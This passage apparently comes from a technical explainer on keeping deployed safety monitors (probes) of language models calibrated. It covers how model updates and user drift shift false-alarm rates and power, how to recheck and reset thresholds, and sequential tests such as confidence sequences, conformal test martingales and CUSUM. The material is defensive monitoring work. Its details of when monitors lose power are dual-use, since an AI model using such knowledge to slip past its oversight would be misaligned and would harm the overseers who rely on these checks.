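The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell by more than half in one. Most of the large changes came from training a raw language model to follow instructions, which a provider is unlikely to do while a probe is in use. Only two of the eight updates to models already trained to follow instructions changed the rate by a factor of two or more. One of those two also halved the power, so routine updates are not safe either.

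The provider can check for the problem with little work by running its stored safe prompts through the updated model and counting how many cross the old threshold. Across all the layers that Shire and Kim examined in their first group of updates, this count caught 94% of the cases in which the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, and it wrongly flagged 11% of the others. A check based on ranking accuracy caught 2%.

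Resetting the threshold on the same prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to 0.98 to 1.02 times its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. The old probe's power on the new model then ranged from 35% to 72%. A repair like Duan's does not replace this step. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version left the false alarm rate wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases and another did so in 13, although both preserved the ranking.

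The check and the reset use labels the provider already has, so the provider can do both before releasing the update. Unlabelled live traffic can replace the stored prompts only if the share of harmful requests stays the same. When Shire and Kim let that share rise from 1% to 5% during an update, the new threshold was much too strict, and power fell to between 21% and 32%.

### Tracking whether errors have increased

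Even if the model stays the same, its users change. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that don't raise the error rate. Their method compares the error rate in operation with the rate before deployment:

1. Compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate from labelled data collected before deployment.
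2. Add a tolerance, for example five percentage points.
3. As labels for live cases arrive, update a lower confidence sequence for the live error rate.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. In tests on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points, shifting the digit horizontally or vertically was the only one of several distortions that consistently triggered alarms, though it is arguably the least serious of them to a human eye.

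Suppose a provider uses this to track the share of a monitor's alarms that are false. Before launch, 80% of 1,000 labelled alarms were false, which gives an upper bound of about 82.5%. Adding a tolerance of five points sets the limit at 87.5%. If the live share rises to 95%, even an ideal test needs at least about 114 labels on average, by a result He and colleagues proved. If the share rises only to 90%, an ideal test needs at least about 1,200 labels on average, or more than two days of alarms at 500 a day.

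The guarantee holds even if the labels come late or in batches, though a three-day delay in labelling postpones the alarm by three days. But using whichever labels come back first would be a mistake. If reviewers settle obvious false alarms in minutes and leave difficult cases for a week, the early labels will overstate the share of false alarms. Measuring missed attacks requires a separate audit of conversations that the monitor cleared, since labelled alarms don't include them.

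If the error rate drifts, this method tracks only its average since deployment. To detect a recent change, Podkopaev and Ramdas start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test detects a change. As with CUSUM, this controls the average time to a false alarm instead of the chance of ever raising one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives a related method that, on average, detects larger increases in the error rate sooner.

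### Betting that new data look strange

Conformal test martingales detect changes without an estimate of the error rate. Each new case gets a score for how strange it is, and the monitor calculates the share $p$ of all the scores so far that are at least as high. If old and new cases come from the same source in random order, every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, apart from a small correction for ties. Someone who thinks the data have changed can bet on low values of $p$, with their capital multiplied by $1.5-p$ after each case. Twelve cases in a row that are stranger than nearly everything before them would raise the capital to more than 100 times its starting value.

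The standard version also reacts to harmless changes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested it in *WATCH* on medical spending data, and it raised an alarm even though a change in the mix of patients had made the predictions slightly more reliable. Their own version gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones, and raises an alarm only if this weighting fails to explain the new scores. It raised no alarm on the spending data. On photographs the researchers had brightened, it raised no alarm for mild changes but did for the most severe one.

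Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly their method detects a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. With a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm, it needed an average of 116 to 190 cases on three datasets, compared with 475 to 813 for the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas. When both methods instead controlled the average time to a false alarm, the advantage was much smaller and disappeared on one dataset. The comparison slightly favours Prinster and colleagues' martingales, because they respond to any change in the scores, while the other method has to establish that errors have increased.

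The main test needs the correct answer for every case it uses, so its delay includes the time reviewers take to label those cases. Prinster and colleagues run a second test alongside it that uses only the inputs and needs no labels. If both raise an alarm, the inputs have become too unfamiliar. If only the main test does, the relationship between inputs and answers has probably changed.

A provider could run a label-free test on probe scores and learn within minutes that an update or a new group of users had shifted them. But live traffic never arrives in random order. Students ask different questions during exams, and office use drops at weekends, so a test for any change will eventually raise an alarm for reasons unrelated to safety.

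Valentin adds that with enough data, a test will reject even a trivial deviation, and therefore recommends stating in advance how large a deviation is acceptable. At a million conversations a day, a CUSUM test tuned to small changes and allowing one false alarm a day could detect a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 1.05% in about a day. That rise adds 500 flags a day, which may or may not be worth investigating.
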